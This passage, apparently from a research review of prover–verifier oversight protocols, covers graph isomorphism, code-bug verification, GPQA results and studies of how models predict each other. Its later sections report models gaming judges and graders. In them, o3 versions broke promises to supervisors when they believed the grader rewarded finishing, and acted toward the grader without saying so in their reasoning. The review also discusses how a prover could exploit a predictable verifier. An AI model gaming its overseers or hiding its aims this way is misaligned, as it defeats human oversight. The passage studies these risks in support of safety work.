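In Hammond and Adam-Day's first task, the verifier had to decide whether two graphs were isomorphic. They generated 10,000 pairs of random graphs with 7 to 11 points, half of them isomorphic, and gave the verifier a network too shallow to solve the task reliably alone. The two sides exchanged messages that named points in the graphs. The verifier learned to classify the isomorphic pairs almost perfectly with nip, but did no better than before with adp, debate or mnip.

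The researchers attribute nip's success to a simple test in which the verifier picks a random point in one graph. If the prover can name a similar point in the other, the graphs are probably isomorphic. But the researchers don't report how evenly the verifier spread its choices, so the experiment doesn't show whether the verifier learned to choose at random. Training also included a small bonus for varied choices, which could have produced some randomness by itself.

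The task did little to reward unpredictability in the verifier. The prover sees the named point before it answers and can't change the graphs, so predicting a single question doesn't help it. Over several questions, prediction could help, because the prover could choose its earlier answers to suit the later questions. But the graphs came from a random generator, and no one searched for pairs that would fool this verifier. A verifier that always asked about the best-connected point might have scored just as well.

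The clearest failures in this experiment came from the verifier's check of the prover's point. When Hammond and Adam-Day made the verifier's network smaller, the verifier could no longer solve the task even with the prover's help, probably because it couldn't tell whether the point was really similar.

### Finding bugs

The second task was to decide whether a Python program does what its written specification requires. The dataset had 4,877 programming problems, each with one correct solution and one with a subtle bug, typically a change of about seven characters. The prover, GPT-4o, argued that the program was correct whether or not it was. The verifier, GPT-4o-mini, asked questions and then accepted or rejected the program. Both models are now more than two years old. After eight rounds of training, the verifier was about 11% more accurate with nip or mnip than a verifier trained to judge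 programs without a prover.

In one of the published conversations, the trained verifier asks how a program handles ties, negative numbers and lists with a single element. These are standard questions for this kind of program, so a prover could easily guess them in advance. The verifier also couldn't run the code. It could only compare the prover's assurances with its own reading of the program, so it might have missed a wrong answer even to a question the prover hadn't predicted.

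Two further measurements suggest that poor judgement caused many of the verifier's errors. Hammond and Adam-Day ran ten conversations about each program and counted the programs on which the verifier decided wrongly every time. The verifier could ask different questions in each conversation, so varying the questions didn't help on these programs. Most protocols had fewer such programs than the verifier trained alone, and mnip had the fewest. Hammond and Adam-Day then replaced the verifier's verdict with the correct one in some of the training conversations, which reduced the number of these programs in every protocol. The new examples mainly taught the verifier to draw the right conclusion from a conversation, and gave it no particular reason to ask less predictable questions.

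These counts don't measure soundness, because they cover only ordinary bugs and one trained prover.

### Hiding the verifier's reasoning from the prover

*Trust but Verify* uses existing models without further training. The prover picks an answer to a multiple-choice question and supports it with three to five short claims. In each round, the verifier accepts the answer, rejects it, or challenges the claim it finds most suspicious or least justified. The protocol treats an answer as reliable if the verifier accepts it and the prover never changed it.

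The prover and verifier keep separate histories, so the prover sees the verifier's challenges but not the reasoning behind them. This makes it harder for the prover to tailor its answers to the verifier's standards. The reasoning is part of the verifier's hidden state, but it protects the verifier only if the prover can't reconstruct it, and a prover with a copy of the verifier could generate likely versions of it. A strategic prover could also steer the verifier towards challenging a sound claim, since the verifier doesn't choose which claim to challenge at random.

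The main experiment used the 198 graduate-level science questions of GPQA Diamond, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the prover. In one variant, Sonnet wrote both the prover's and the verifier's parts in a single response.

| Verifier | Answers accepted unchanged | Correct among these | Correct among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 77% | 84.2% | 52.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, required to challenge at least once | 65% | 89.9% | 60.9% |
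| Sonnet 4.6 in the same response, required to challenge at least once | 63% | 83.9% | 70.3% |

Sonnet always accepted its own answer when no challenge was required. When one was required, the gap between accepted and other answers was 13.6 percentage points, less than half of Haiku's 29-point gap under the same requirement.

A model that writes both parts can fully predict the challenge, which may explain some of this difference. But the verifier also changed from Haiku to Sonnet, and a model may miss flaws in reasoning it has just produced. Separating these explanations would require running Sonnet as a verifier with its own history, which the GPQA experiment didn't do. It is also unclear whether deliberation works better than simpler methods. Sampling Sonnet eight times and keeping only unanimous answers covered 72% of the questions, and 91.5% of those answers were correct.

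On Humanity's Last Exam, the harder test, the result for Sonnet and Haiku reversed. Of the answers accepted unchanged, 15.2% were correct, compared with 22.3% of the rest. *Trust but Verify* explains that Haiku could challenge answers in areas it partly understood, but accepted what it couldn't evaluate at all. The prover's ability to predict the verifier can't explain this failure, because the protocol assumes an honest prover that defends its best answer and doesn't try to exploit the verifier.

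### How well models predict each other

A prover that doesn't have the verifier's weights has to infer the verifier's habits from what it knows about other models, including itself.

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, asked 21 open models questions such as which of two words better continues a sentence, and compared each model's answers with the probabilities that it and the other models gave to those words. The more alike two models were, the better one's answers predicted the other's probabilities. A model's answers predicted its own probabilities no better than those of a nearly identical model trained from different random starting values. However, all the correlations were weak. In the grammar part of the study, none exceeded 0.25, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

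*The One-Word Census* (2026), a study of 105 models, found that models from the same family gave the same rare one-word answers more often than their general tendencies would predict. A prover from the verifier's family might therefore guess some of the verifier's choices that a prover from another family would miss.

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, compared several ways to predict a model's behaviour on nine evaluations. One of them measures how often a model abandons a correct answer when a user objects, for different school and university subjects. The researchers scored each prediction by how well it tracked the differences between such situations:

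| Basis of the prediction | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model's own forecast, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model's own forecast, after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| Other models' forecasts about themselves, after seeing the same questions | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

So a prover could learn more about an unfamiliar verifier by testing other models than by asking the verifier about itself. This didn't work on one evaluation of whether agents break the policies they are supposed to follow, where the correlation between other models' behaviour and the target's was −0.09.

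The larger models in the study were not detectably better at predicting their own behavior, although the uncertainty was too wide to rule out a small improvement. Where they did improve, they seemed to predict better how AI assistants in general behave, which is more useful than self-prediction for a prover facing someone else's model.

Researchers disagree about whether models also have special knowledge of themselves. *Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) reports that they do. In one test, a model had to name a particular word among the first ten of an answer it hadn't yet written, without reasoning first. Success rates ranged from 38% to 60%, depending on the model. Across all the tests, models generally predicted themselves better than other models predicted them. But unlike Song and colleagues' comparison, this one didn't adjust for how similar the models were.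 *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) found no consistent advantage when models predicted whether their own answers would be correct.

Even strong models can mispredict simple things about their own behaviour. Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, asked Claude Opus 4.7 how likely it was to use certain built-in functions in a short program. It said 92%, but only one of its five attempts used any of them. Training on records of a model's behaviour improved such forecasts, but the results again showed no consistent sign of special self-knowledge.

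Explaining its decisions may also make a verifier easier to predict. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanations of its answers help other models predict its behaviour, more so than explanations written by different models.

No prover in these experiments was asked to predict a verifier's next question. The experiments measured word preferences, short answers and average rates of behaviour, which are relevant to predicting challenges only if the verifier chooses them by habit. The measurements of models' random choices showed that it often does, unless an outside program picks them at random.

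### Acting on beliefs about a grader

A prover can also adapt to what the verifier appears to reward, without predicting any particular challenge. Lyu, Zhao and Qin found in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) that models trained against a fixed model judge can learn to give wrong answers that the judge accepts.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models act on their beliefs about a grader, the automated process that scores their work. The researchers, from the safety lab Apollo Research and OpenAI, used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in one training run, without safety training. They trained two copies of each version on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. In the other, these preferences are reversed.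 Both copies then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a task.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% |

Across 14 coding evaluations, the models also increasingly sided with the grader during training on harmless matters such as which quotation marks to use. When the documents described a conflict between two other authorities, such as users and developers, the models' preferences changed comparatively little during training. Training a model specifically to cheat on tests had an even stronger effect. In OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, it raised the average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

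The documents described the rule the grader applied, but not which items it would check. The broken promises therefore depend on a rule that, as described, rewarded the wrong thing, and not on predicting a random draw. The late version of o3 usually kept its promise when it believed that the grader valued honesty, so the same disposition would do little harm under a rule with no gaps. It becomes dangerous if the model learns that a verifier rarely checks certain parts of an argument, although Højmark and colleagues didn't test that case.

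An overseer can't rely on a model's written reasoning to reveal such behaviour. In tests designed to provoke it, two versions of o3 mentioned the grader in 30–32% of their transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%.
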